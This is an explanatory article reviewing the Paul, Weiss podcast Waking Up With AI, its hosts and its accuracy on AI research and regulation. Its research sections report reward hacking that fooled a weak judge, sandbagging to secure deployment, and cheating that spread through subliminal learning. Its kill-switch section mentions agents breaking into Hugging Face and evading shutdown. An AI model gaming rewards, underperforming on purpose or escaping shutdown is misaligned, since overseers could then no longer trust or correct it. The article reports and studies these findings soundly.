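# Waking Up With AI, the Paul, Weiss podcast on artificial intelligence and law

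## What is Waking Up With AI, and who makes it?

*Waking Up With AI* is a weekly podcast about artificial intelligence and the law. The New York law firm Paul, Weiss, Rifkind, Wharton & Garrison (Paul, Weiss) has produced it since March 2024 and posts transcripts on its website. Katherine Forrest, a partner at the firm and a former federal judge, has been a host from the beginning. Her first co-host, Anna Gressel, left in 2025, and her current co-host is Scott Caravello. Episodes now last about twenty minutes and require no technical training to follow. Subjects include new AI models, research papers, computer chips, statutes, lawsuits and executive orders.

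A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Laws often define such models by cost or by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its developers intend. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities.

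### History

The first episode, "Defining AI", came out on 7 March 2024. According to the notes in Paul, Weiss' *Waking Up With AI* (2024), Forrest and Gressel used it to "highlight their expertise advising clients" and then discussed what counts as AI, a problem for anyone who writes rules for AI. Two weeks later they discussed whether a company should buy a large language model or build its own.

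Much of the podcast's output from that first spring sounds like a briefing for corporate lawyers. The early episodes that Paul, Weiss listed on Apple's podcast service cover compliance programs, the risks of using outside vendors, and indemnification (who pays if an AI product gets its user sued). By the summer the hosts were also explaining how models work. One episode covered "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a model runs on any given input, and another covered Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture behind most language models. The hosts continued to cover the law too, with episodes in August on the EU's AI Act and Colorado's AI law.

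Paul, Weiss numbers the episodes of *Waking Up With AI*. It released number 42 on 19 December 2024 and number 43 on 2 January 2025. By early March 2026 its feed had 104 episodes, ten of them from that year, so the firm released 52 in 2025. The podcast directory Pod Engine listed 137 episodes as of 15 October 2026, and Paul, Weiss had added at least three more by November.

| Year | Episodes | Average length |
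| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 42 | about 11 minutes (May to November) |
| 2025 | 52 | about 20 minutes (late May to December) |
| 2026 | 43 by 15 October | about 20 minutes (January to early March) |

The averages cover only the months in brackets, but episodes have clearly grown longer. An episode on AI safety in June 2024 ran less than seven minutes, while one on the White House's AI Action Plan in July 2025 ran 33. Most of the change came in the autumn of 2024. The last two episodes Paul, Weiss listed for that November ran 19 and 20 minutes. Forrest used to talk of a "dog-walk length", and the firm still promises the day's developments "just in time for your first cup of coffee".

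According to the Paul, Weiss listing, Gressel's last episode was "AI Changes Coding", on 28 August 2025. Forrest then presented six episodes alone, through 9 October. Each host had occasionally presented alone before (Gressel did so as late as 7 August), but never for six episodes in a row. On 16 October Caravello joined as a "special guest" to discuss SB 53, California's new law on frontier developers. In the transcript, *Legislative Developments*, Forrest jokes that he will be back "only if the tryout works out". He has been the regular co-host since, though the firm's standing description of the show names only Forrest.

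On 5 November 2025, the global law firm Freshfields (2025) announced Gressel as a partner and co-head of its AI practice. She had been a partner at Paul, Weiss for less than a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Paul Weiss Tech Partner Bolts to Head Freshfields AI Practice* (2025).

### The hosts

Forrest, nominated by President Obama, was a federal trial judge in Manhattan, in the Southern District of New York, from October 2011 to September 2018. She handled several thousand criminal and civil cases there, including several dozen patent cases, according to Paul, Weiss' profile *Katherine B. Forrest*. Before becoming a judge, she was a Deputy Assistant Attorney General in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. She joined Paul, Weiss in January 2023, according to LEADERS's *Katherine Forrest*, and the podcast began a little over a year later.

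She is now vice chair of the firm and co-chair of its Global Artificial Intelligence Group, which litigates for clients and advises them on coming regulation and their legal exposure. Her own practice also includes cryptocurrency, high-speed trading and intellectual property. She teaches a course on quantitative methods and the law at New York University and co-chairs an AI initiative for New Jersey's courts. She has written books on AI in the justice system and, most recently, on superintelligence.

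Gressel's work at the firm was closer to day-to-day product advice. According to the Paul, Weiss page *Anna R. Gressel*, she counseled companies on AI safety, intellectual property, governance and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). She defended companies in lawsuits and regulatory inquiries over AI, and often served as "global AI policy counsel" to large companies, which included advising them on legislative efforts. Her clients came from technology, asset management, banking, insurance and the life sciences. In college, she won the senior prize in neuroscience.

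Caravello told listeners in his first episode that he got into the field "totally by chance". He had worked on a matter about how lending laws apply to AI, and found he liked the puzzle of fitting old statutes to new technology.

All three, then, came to AI as lawyers. In that same episode, Forrest and Caravello discussed how much technology an AI lawyer has to know. Forrest said she tries to keep up with basically all of it as it happens. Caravello called for deep familiarity with the fundamentals and a sense of where AI is heading over the next six months to a year. The law firm's podcast probably gives whole episodes to memory chips because the hosts regard technical reading as part of the job.

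### What an episode sounds like

Most episodes open with a few minutes of personal chat. In *AI: Transformative or Hype?*, from October 2024, Forrest was at home in New York at 8:30 in the morning with coffee from her favorite cafe, and Gressel was in Abu Dhabi, where it was later in the day. Four weeks later, in *New AI Developments*, Gressel was back in New York and regretted taking a red-eye flight. Caravello's tryout began with a question about his baseball team, the Mets, who had just collapsed.

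Then the hosts discuss a development, sometimes two or three, in ordinary language. One raises a point and the other fills in the background, and they define terms as they go. In the SB 53 episode, Forrest explains that frontier models are the most advanced ones and offers "transparency" as the one word to remember about the law.

The conversation usually includes a brief practical point for companies. For SB 53, it was a sentence or so advising compliance staff at frontier developers to check the compute thresholds and study the whistleblower provisions. A June 2025 episode offered pointers for companies that deploy AI in several countries, and a December 2025 episode suggested steps against deepfakes, such as keeping records of where a recording came from. A company could not run a compliance program on advice this short, but it would know which questions to take to a lawyer.

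The podcast gives law and technology roughly equal time. Judging by Paul, Weiss's summaries, five of the eleven episodes between Caravello's arrival and the end of 2025 were mainly about a statute, a court case or an executive order. The other six started from the technology, covering video generation, self-driving cars, new models from Anthropic and Google, and, in two episodes, deepfakes.

Guests are rare, and most have been colleagues. In January 2026, Roberto Gonzalez and Sam Kleiner of the firm's sanctions and anti-money-laundering group talked about AI in banks. The firm billed that episode as the first to feature guests, although Matthew Robinson had joined the hosts the previous October to discuss algorithmic price fixing. John Carlin, who chairs the firm's cybersecurity and national security practices, came on in March 2026 to discuss Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The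 notable guest from outside the firm is Brian Daly, who runs the division of the US Securities and Exchange Commission that oversees investment funds and their advisers. In an interview around the end of September 2026, he described how the agency is using AI in its work and encouraging innovation in the securities industry.

Since about spring 2026, the show notes have also linked to sources. The notes for the 8 October 2026 episode link to a White House document and to the research paper behind HardFlow, a method for keeping robots' actions within safety limits. Before the notes included these links, listeners who wanted to check a claim about a paper generally had to find the paper themselves.

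### Why a law firm makes it

The podcast is marketing, and the firm is fairly open about that. From the first episode on, almost all the show notes have carried a link inviting listeners to learn more about the firm's AI practice, and both Forrest and Gressel listed the podcast among their credentials on their profile pages. Paul, Weiss also states at the foot of the show's page that the site "contains attorney advertising", but this is weaker evidence because the label covers the entire website and other firms use it too. Freshfields put nearly the same words under its announcement about Gressel.

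The weekly podcast explains a new statute or AI model in twenty minutes, giving listeners a free sample of what Paul, Weiss's AI practice sells. The firm has about 1,600 lawyers, according to Benchmark Litigation's *Paul Weiss Rifkind Wharton & Garrison*, and acts for many of the world's largest companies, asset managers and financial institutions. These clients need to hear early about rules that will affect them, from someone who understands the technology. The legal directory Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence* ranking puts the firm's AI practice in its top band and names one client, the investment company Apollo Global Management, which the firm has advised on AI compliance and regulation.

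Whether the firm also works for the companies that build frontier models matters more to a listener, since the hosts regularly discuss how the law should treat them. There appears to be no court filing that shows Paul, Weiss acting for an AI developer in a dispute over AI. In one large copyright case, which book authors brought against several AI companies, the defendants chose other firms. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic enlists lawyers from White & Case for defense in copyright suit* (2026) lists White & Case for Anthropic, Mayer Brown for Perplexity and Dunn Isaacson Rhee for Meta. But law firms also give confidential advice, which court filings don't show, and Freshfields credits Gressel with a long record of representing "some of the most sophisticated AI labs", without naming any or saying at which firm she did so.

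Paul, Weiss has announced work for investors in Anthropic, the AI developer that makes the Claude models. Paul, Weiss' *General Atlantic Invests in Anthropic AI* reports that the firm advised the investment company General Atlantic on its part in a $13 billion round that valued Anthropic at $183 billion. Forrest was on the team. Paul, Weiss' *General Atlantic to Invest in New Anthropic-Led Enterprise Services Firm* reports that the firm later advised both General Atlantic and Apollo on investing in a new company that Anthropic and a group of investors set up to bring Claude into other businesses. In both deals the firm's clients were the investors, not Anthropic. The connection is relevant because the podcast's hosts often discuss Anthropic, including its copyright litigation, its model releases and, in November 2026, an outside assessment of its research by the evaluator METR.

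Some of the firm's other ties to technology companies have little to do with frontier AI. Above the Law's *Paul Weiss Loses Two More Litigation Partners* (2026) lists Amazon, Google and Tencent among the clients of Gonzalez, the January guest, who was then leaving for another firm. All three companies develop AI, but his field is sanctions and money laundering. Paul, Weiss has also helped design a product for Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Harvey (2025) calls the firm the "core design partner" for a tool that lets lawyers build their own automated workflows, and says it was the first firm to use such workflows. That makes Paul, Weiss a customer and collaborator of Harvey, which is different from being its counsel. As for the hosts' own investments, Forrest said in the SB 53 episode that people at the firm have to clear all stock trades with its risk group.

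### Awards and audience

Paul, Weiss has called the podcast "award-winning" since at least March 2025. In May 2024 the firm called it only "innovative". The one recognition on record from the months between is the show's inclusion in "Lawyer Up: 16 Big Law Podcasts to Tune Into", a list by the legal news service Law.com International. (Big Law means the largest and most profitable commercial law firms.) The firm announced this in August 2024 in *"Waking Up With AI" Podcast Recognized as One of Best Law Podcasts* (2024). The list singled out the episode on frontier models and their risks. Most people would not call being one of sixteen recommendations an award, and neither the show's description nor the hosts' profiles name any other recognition.

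There is no public audience figure. Pod Engine counts 48 ratings, 24 on Apple's US service and 24 on Spotify, averaging 4.9 out of 5, and warns that ratings don't measure listeners. Paul, Weiss had five subscribers and 58 plays after 55 episodes on Castbox, a small app, which is almost no evidence of its audience on the larger services. The ratings hardly suggest a mass following, but the firm may not need one. A few dozen corporate legal chiefs who listen every week could be worth more to it than a large general audience.

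## How does it explain AI research, and how accurate is it?

The hosts usually get the main idea of a research paper right, and they often discuss a paper within weeks of its publication. They are less reliable on the conditions under which a result holds, and on names, dates and numbers mentioned in passing.

The hosts choose difficult subjects. Forrest devoted a whole episode, *Understanding Grokking*, to the way some models start to generalize long after their training appears complete. Another episode, *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?*, covers Anthropic's research on a "global workspace" inside its models.

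### Confessions

Episode 98, from January 2026, covers two papers. The first, OpenAI's "Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions" (3 December 2025), addresses reward hacking, a common problem in training. Developers reward a model for answers that score well, and the model sometimes learns to score well without doing what they wanted. The answer can still look fine to a reader.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to produce a second output, a report on its own answer, when a system message requests it. The report lists every stated or implied instruction that applied, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any ambiguities or hard judgment calls. A separate reward model grades the report only for honesty, and this grade does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it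 therefore keeps any reward the cheating earned and gets another for the admission.

On tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that in 11 of the 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the times it misbehaved. The 4.4% is a share of all answers, including those that followed instructions, so a model that rarely misbehaved could have a low rate even if it failed to confess half the time.

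The transcript of Paul, Weiss' *Confessions of a Large Language Model* gets most of this design right. Forrest starts by questioning the paper's title, because the method helps people monitor LLMs and is "not really about training LLMs to be more honest" in their answers. OpenAI likewise lists as a limitation that confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it. The hosts also explain the judge and the separate reward, and they call the work a proof of concept, as OpenAI does.

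The hosts also cover the most surprising experiment, in which OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge, one that was easy to fool, for both the answers and the confessions. In one task the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of the true count, which fooled the judge because it was bad at counting. But the model admitted in its confession that it had broken the word-count rule, and the rate at which it confessed such failures rose to nearly 100% during training. Caravello explains well that even if the model "sweet-talks the judge", it still admits the shortcut afterward. Neither host mentions the letter example, which would have made the experiment much easier to picture.

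The biggest omission is why the method might work, since a model that can fool the judge about its answer might also fool it about its confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, give OpenAI's hypothesis that telling the truth is easier than keeping up a lie. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating earns more reward on average. When the model then has to confess, a lie might again work half the time, but the model can also show how it cheated, which is easy for a judge to check. If that convinces the judge more than half the time, honesty earns more reward. The hosts say only that the separate reward avoids encouraging the original misbehavior. They leave out that a model would learn to keep quiet if it were penalized for confessing.

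Forrest also adds a condition to the main result. She says the 11-out-of-12 figure applies when the model behaved badly "and knew it". DeepLearning.AI's summary has no such condition. She goes on to call the method "a lie detector, if you will, not an ignorance detector", and Caravello says that confessions "won't work as well" after hallucinations, because the model doesn't know it has anything to confess. There is something to this. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion. But the model did much better on hallucinations than a listener would guess. These are the results from five hallucination tests, as shares of all answers:

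| | Confessed to hallucinating | Did not confess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The published shares, which add up to only 95.3%, imply that the model admitted about 93% of its hallucinations and that roughly a fifth of its confessions were false. The hosts don't mention false confessions, but a company that wanted to use this method as an alarm would need to know how common they are.

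Caravello's statement that the confession reward "doesn't affect how the model responds to the initial prompt" is also too strong. OpenAI keeps the rewards apart, but the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) produce both the answer and the confession. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which proposes a rival method, raises the possibility that training the shared weights for honesty could make the model worse at its normal tasks. Its method puts the honest persona in an add-on that stays off while the model answers.

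Forrest hopes that confessions can expose scheming. Barak and colleagues later found that training made the model admit bad behavior more clearly on most tests, but it seemed to do worse on a test for sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. Most of the apparent failures were borderline. The model admitted submitting wrong answers but left out its motive, which was to avoid scoring above 50%, because it would not be deployed if it did.

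In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied training that rewards only correct answers. They ran the same training on a small model 20 times, using arithmetic puzzles. Across these runs, the model solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of its failures. The study doesn't test OpenAI's method, which does reward honesty.

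 It does suggest that developers can't count on models to admit failure unless they train for it.

The second half of the episode is about Google DeepMind's "Distributional AGI Safety", which describes how AGI could emerge from many limited agents passing tasks to one another. Caravello clearly explains the economic argument that businesses will use cheaper, good-enough models for most work, so markets will build systems that route each task to a suitable agent. Forrest's comparison with "mixture of experts" is less helpful, because those experts are parts of a single model. The hosts then cover a four-layer safety plan in a few minutes. Caravello warns that he is not being exhaustive, and both hosts tell listeners to read the papers.

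### Subliminal learning

Paul, Weiss released Gressel's solo episode on subliminal learning on 7 August 2025. The research paper had come out 16 days earlier, on 22 July, according to Willison's *Subliminal Learning* (2025).

The researchers had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, and it came to prefer owls too, though the data never mentioned them. Gressel explains this clearly in Paul, Weiss' *Subliminal Learning in AI* and sees why it matters. Developers often train one model on another's output, and filtering that output for bad content may not remove bad traits.

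She also gives the main limitation, but not quite correctly. She says traits passed only between models with the same "underlying architecture", for example from one GPT model to another. The technology news site The Decoder also wrote "architecture". *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) explains that transfer in the original experiments depended on whether both models came from the same base model. Two models can share an architecture, which is roughly a blueprint, and still have entirely different weights.

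Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much this matters in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They tested small Pythia models and counted how often a student picked up a preference more strongly than any student in a control group. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. It happened in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points, when the two shared an architecture but had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order. Transfer between different architectures was also weak, but it did occur, so the limit is less absolute than it looked in 2025.

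Gressel goes beyond the evidence when she suggests that an AI agent could absorb a harmful trait from innocent-looking numbers on a website. The student models in these experiments changed because researchers fine-tuned them, which altered their weights, and reading a web page doesn't do that. The danger would be more plausible if a company later trained a model on what its agents had collected.

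Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, usually trained with a method called LoRA. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect with full training, in a Pythia model. Dubiński and colleagues used it to pass on cheating, not just animal preferences. They trained student models on numbers from a teacher they had steered to cheat at chess, and the students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Gressel was right to raise the possibility that reward hacking could spread this way.

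### Do language models reason?

In November 2024, Forrest and Gressel discussed whether language models reason or only predict the next word. They began with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, who argued that such models manipulate the form of language without access to its meaning. In *The Evolution of AI Reasoning*, Gressel admits that she had called language models next-word predictors on panels. Forrest didn't fault the paper, given when it was written, but thought newer models, especially OpenAI's o1, had made it outdated.

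Forrest had two main arguments. The first was that o1 could do mathematics, physics and chemistry at a level that was hard to explain as parroting. This has held up well, as models have become far more capable since. The second, weaker argument was that o1 produced a chain of thought, a written series of steps toward its answer, so people could see "that it is reasoning". But the model generates that text too, and a model good enough at parroting could produce convincing steps. Forrest also relied on OpenAI's announcement that o1 "thinks before it answers", which she considered more informational than marketing. Predicting words doesn't rule out reasoning, since a model may need to reason to predict them well.

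Safety researchers now ask the more practical question of how much of a model's reasoning the written steps reveal. Barak and colleagues distinguish reasoning that appears in the chain of thought from reasoning that stays in the model's activations, its internal numerical states. They found that confessions worked even when the model wrote no chain of thought. They still value the written steps, which may reveal problems nobody thought to ask about in a confession. Forrest was right that a chain of thought helps people understand a model, but it is not a full record of the model's reasoning.

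### Names, dates and numbers

Most of the podcast's outright mistakes come in asides. In episode 84, on California's SB 53, Forrest says she can't remember whether the EU AI Act's compute threshold is 10^25 or 10^26 operations, only that President Biden's executive order used the other one. The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the EU threshold as 10^25. Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), used 10^26, and so does SB 53, as Forrest correctly says. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would exceed the EU threshold but neither American one.

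She also expands FLOPs as floating-point operations "per second", which measures a computer's speed, but these laws count the total operations used in training. Whoever prepared the transcript for Paul, Weiss dropped the superscripts, so the thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ appear as "1025" and "1026".

In the same passage, from October 2025, Forrest calls Grok-5 "relatively new". She seems to have meant Grok 4, then the flagship model of Elon Musk's company xAI. "Four" and "five" don't sound alike, so this is probably not a transcription error.

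Episode 130, which the hosts taped on 28 August 2026, has a similar mix. In Paul, Weiss' *Bill Gates on the "Turbulent AI Era"*, Forrest praises the dexterity of robots from "Boston Scientific", a maker of medical devices. She must have meant Boston Dynamics, and a transcriber is unlikely to have misheard "Dynamics" as "Scientific". "Unitary", for the Chinese robot maker Unitree, could easily be a mishearing, as could "Hidden Signals and Data" in Gressel's title for the subliminal learning paper, where the original has "in Data". The transcripts do contain clerical errors, such as a line of Caravello's about New Orleans that appears twice in episode 98.

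In episode 130, Forrest correctly dates OpenAI's paper "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" to April 2026, but a few minutes later she interrupts herself to change the date to 9 June. The podcast had already discussed the paper on 16 April, though OpenAI may have posted something further in June.

The accuracy of a definition can depend on whether the term is part of the episode's main topic. In January, while discussing the confessions paper, Forrest correctly explained reward hacking as finding shortcuts to game the reward system. In August, when it came up in passing, she described it as AI "being incented to actually achieve certain metrics", which describes ordinary training and leaves out the cheating. She added that the subject probably needed its own episode.

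The podcast is a good way to find out which papers are worth reading and roughly what the researchers did. The Gates episode was taped two days after his 6,000-word essay appeared, when few busy lawyers would have finished reading it. A listener who needs a compute threshold, a success rate or the limits of an experiment should check the source.

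## What does it say about regulating frontier AI and about liability?

The hosts explain what a law would require and who would have to comply, but seldom say whether they think it is a good law. Their summaries of state statutes are mostly sound, but they make more mistakes about what the federal government is doing. They give their opinions most freely on court procedure, where Forrest can draw on her years as a judge.

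### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Forrest and Gressel explained it that July in *Checking in on Recent AI Regulatory Efforts*, when Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed it.

The bill covered large developers whose models cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, if the distillation cost at least $5 million. Distillation takes less computing, so the $100 million threshold alone would miss capable models made cheaply. Developers would have to write safety protocols against risks such as help with biological weapons, publish them with trade secrets removed, and report serious safety incidents.

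"Critical harm" meant 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or damage of $1 billion or more. Gressel pointed out that the damage figure was double the one in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York's attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Forrest also mentioned a clause on "piercing the corporate veil", which would let courts look past a company's structure if the company had arranged its affairs to avoid enforcement. She wasn't sure the clause would add anything to the common law.

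Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is now $1 million. Gressel had warned that amendments were possible, but the July 2025 episode is now out of date because it lacks the revenue test and gives a maximum fine for a first violation that is ten times the current one.

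### California's SB 53

Gressel expected RAISE to be the first law of its kind in the country, but California's SB 53 came first. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, over concerns that its standards were too broad and would stifle innovation. He then asked experts from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for a "science-based" approach, and signed SB 53 in September 2025.

In the next month's episode, Caravello says the new law left out the off switch, testing before launch and audits by outside firms. The law kept the protections for whistleblowers. Large developers must publish a general safety framework, issue a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and disclose safety incidents. They must also assess when a model poses a "catastrophic risk", which Forrest describes as contributing to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion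 in damage.

Most of these duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million, though smaller frontier developers must also publish reports on their models. Forrest finds the revenue test interesting because a developer can spend heavily on research and sell very little. Although she doesn't say so, a well-funded company with a dangerous model and few customers would escape the heaviest duties.

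The hosts' one-word summary of SB 53, "transparency", is good but a little too narrow. Caravello contrasts the law with one that would test whether developers meet obligations to manage risk. But California can also penalize a large developer that doesn't keep the commitments it chose to make in its published framework.

The California and New York laws are now similar. In October 2025 Forrest didn't know whether their definitions would match, but both now use a $500 million revenue threshold. Their deadlines for reporting incidents differ, at 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

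### Was the moratorium "not preemption"?

While New York was debating RAISE, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of the federal budget bill. Forrest had heard people call this preemption and corrected them, saying "it's not preemption; it's a moratorium". She said preemption requires Congress to pass a law that usually displaces specific state laws. A moratorium leaves the state laws on the books but stops their enforcement.

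This distinction doesn't work for the original proposal. As Forrest read it out a week later, the proposal would have stopped states from enforcing rules "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems. Congress would have enacted it by statute, like any other preemption, and Congress can preempt a whole field of state law as well as particular acts. Preempted laws usually stay on the books too, because a federal statute makes them unenforceable without repealing them. Forrest partly withdrew the distinction when she and Gressel returned to the subject in *The State of U.S. AI Policy*, where she called preemption "the same thing" done "in a different way".

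She had a better case for the last compromise the Senate considered. It was a condition on a grant that would have applied only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in broadband funding, so a state could have turned down the money and kept enforcing its laws. The time limit also mattered in practice, since companies would still have had to prepare for the state laws to take effect again.

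The hosts taped the first episode on 24 June, but Paul, Weiss didn't release it until 3 July, two days after the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. They taped an update that day, and it came out a week later. In it, Forrest predicted that Congress would find preemption hard to pass if it couldn't pass a moratorium. So far she has been right. California's law is in force, and New York has opened registration for developers.

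### Federal proposals

President Trump tried another approach in December 2025, with an executive order against state AI laws. Paul, Weiss's summary of that month's episode describes a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws in court, broadband funding tied to each state's AI rules, and possible preemption through federal agencies.

A four-page White House framework came next. In *The Race to Regulate AI in America*, Forrest and Caravello compared it with a proposal from Senator Marsha Blackburn. The White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their laws on child protection and zoning, and control over their own use of AI. The White House didn't want a new AI regulator, and it urged Congress to avoid vague liability standards. Forrest pointed out that the framework gave no details on how to do that.

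Blackburn agreed with the White House about protecting children and making data centers pay for their power, but not about copyright. The White House believes that training AI on copyrighted work is lawful, and it asked Congress to let the courts decide. Blackburn would amend the Copyright Act so that developers couldn't defend such training as fair use. The hosts explain this conflict well, and Forrest reads the framework closely, noting that its copyright section opens with AI outputs and then deals mostly with training.

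Forrest wrongly says that the White House released the framework on 26 March 2026. *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) gives the date as 20 March, as do Fechner, Shapanka and Klein. The hosts also call Blackburn's text a bill when it was a discussion draft. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) describes the draft as the most comprehensive federal AI legislation yet proposed. Caravello told listeners not to overstate its significance, which was sensible because the White House had contradicted it within days.

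In *Special Edition*, an extra episode released in June, Forrest and Caravello explain a new executive order. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a new model with advanced cyber capabilities for 30 days before releasing it. A leaked draft had said 90 days. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, would develop a classified test to determine which models qualify. Caravello thought that earlier voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI showed "a workable path forward", though he also asked whether developers would sign up.

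Under one clause, this order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States or any other person. Presidents put this clause in nearly every executive order, including President Biden's 2023 order on AI. It means that the order itself gives nobody a new right to sue, but it doesn't take away claims that people already have under other laws. Forrest makes too much of the clause when she takes it to mean that nobody can sue the government, or potentially the private testers, if the reviewers miss a danger.

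### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the summer of 2026, Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress, reviving the off-switch requirement that California had dropped. The bill drew more attention after AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. As Forrest explains in *Recursive Self-Improvement and the Road to Superintelligence*, it would amend the Homeland Security Act to require the largest developers to maintain a way to stop a model or cut off its users. Developers would respond to trouble in stages, with a full shutdown as the last resort. The argument for the bill is that the government needs some way, directly or through the developer, to deal with a model that causes a crisis or is about to.

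Forrest considers kill switches "incredibly hard to implement". She says there are many models, and a model can have offshoots, which are tools that reason and act much as it does. Electricity also comes from many places, since a single city may have several grids and some hydropower and wind power never reaches a main grid.

The offshoots are a real problem, because an agent may already have started other programs by the time someone stops it. The electricity matters less, because a developer that runs a model on its own or rented servers can shut it down without cutting the power. The bill seems to refer to this kind of switch. Power would matter only if a model had escaped to machines that the developer didn't control. Open-weight models are a harder case, since anyone can download and run them and the developer can't switch off the copies. Forrest discusses two Chinese open-weight models,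 Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, in the same episode but doesn't connect them to the bill.

She would like developers to build in "situational awareness" so that a model will stop and "phone home" if it is somewhere it shouldn't be. This could help with a model that strays by mistake, but a kill switch is meant for one that doesn't stop on its own.

Forrest also doubts that the bill will pass, because such bills "go out for comment" and the technology moves on. The comment process is part of agency rulemaking. Bills instead go to committees, though many do die there.

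### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six firms signed and that the terms cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the terms include independent audits and that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Basu (2026) skeptically summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

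The hosts discussed the accord in their 8 October episode, and Paul, Weiss describes it in the show notes as a "voluntary pact". The accord includes outside audits, but only as a promise. Such audits were among the requirements that California dropped between SB 1047 and SB 53.

### Who pays when AI causes harm?

In the SB 53 episode, the hosts also mentioned a Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley that would treat AI systems as products. Under product liability law, makers and sellers of these systems would then be responsible for harm caused by defects. This could matter a great deal to an injured person, who can sometimes win a product liability case without proving that the maker was careless.

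The hosts gave the bill only a few sentences. Caravello found it fascinating and promised to return to it if it gained support, and Forrest saw some tension with the administration's AI Action Plan. Neither discussed what counts as a defect in a model that behaves differently from one use to the next, which may be the hardest question.

They have spent longer on contracts. In *Indemnification Issues in the AI Space* (May 2024), Forrest and Gressel discussed indemnities, which are promises to cover another company's losses. One company may develop an AI model, another adapt it and a third sell the product to the public. Each may want someone else to bear the risk of a copyright claim, a biased result or an injury by a robot. Forrest warned that a company may think its whole product is protected when its indemnity covers only one of the models inside. Gressel said there was no market standard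 yet for who should bear which risk.

An indemnity is of little use if nobody can tell which part failed. Forrest discussed this problem in September 2025 in *The Increasing Importance of Knowing Your Model's Provenance*, comparing a model's provenance to a chain of custody, the record of everyone who has handled a piece of evidence. A company should know which base model a tool uses, who has modified it, what data went into it, and whether the vendor can push updates without asking.

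AI agents make liability harder to assign because they pass work to one another. Forrest imagines a hospital that uses several agents to decide which patients need care first. One agent hands a patient's case to the next, and later someone alleges that the hospital made the wrong decision. The fault could lie with the developer or with any of several vendors, and the hospital may have insurance for one vendor but not another. She doesn't say who would be liable, which would depend on the contracts and the facts. She advises keeping a provenance record for each model, updating it whenever the model or workflow changes, and pressing vendors for the information even if no customer has asked them for it before.

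The hosts came back to agents in autumn 2026. According to the summaries by Paul, Weiss, one episode covered ways to trace an agent's actions, such as giving each agent its own identity and keeping signed audit trails. Another was about who is liable when a customer's personal agent deals with a bank.

### Are conversations with a chatbot privileged?

The hosts' best legal discussion covers two rulings from 10 February 2026. In American litigation, each side can demand the other's relevant documents unless a protection applies. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice. The work product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. In *AI Tools, Privilege, and Work Product*, Forrest and Caravello explain how two courts applied these protections to chatbots and reached opposite results.

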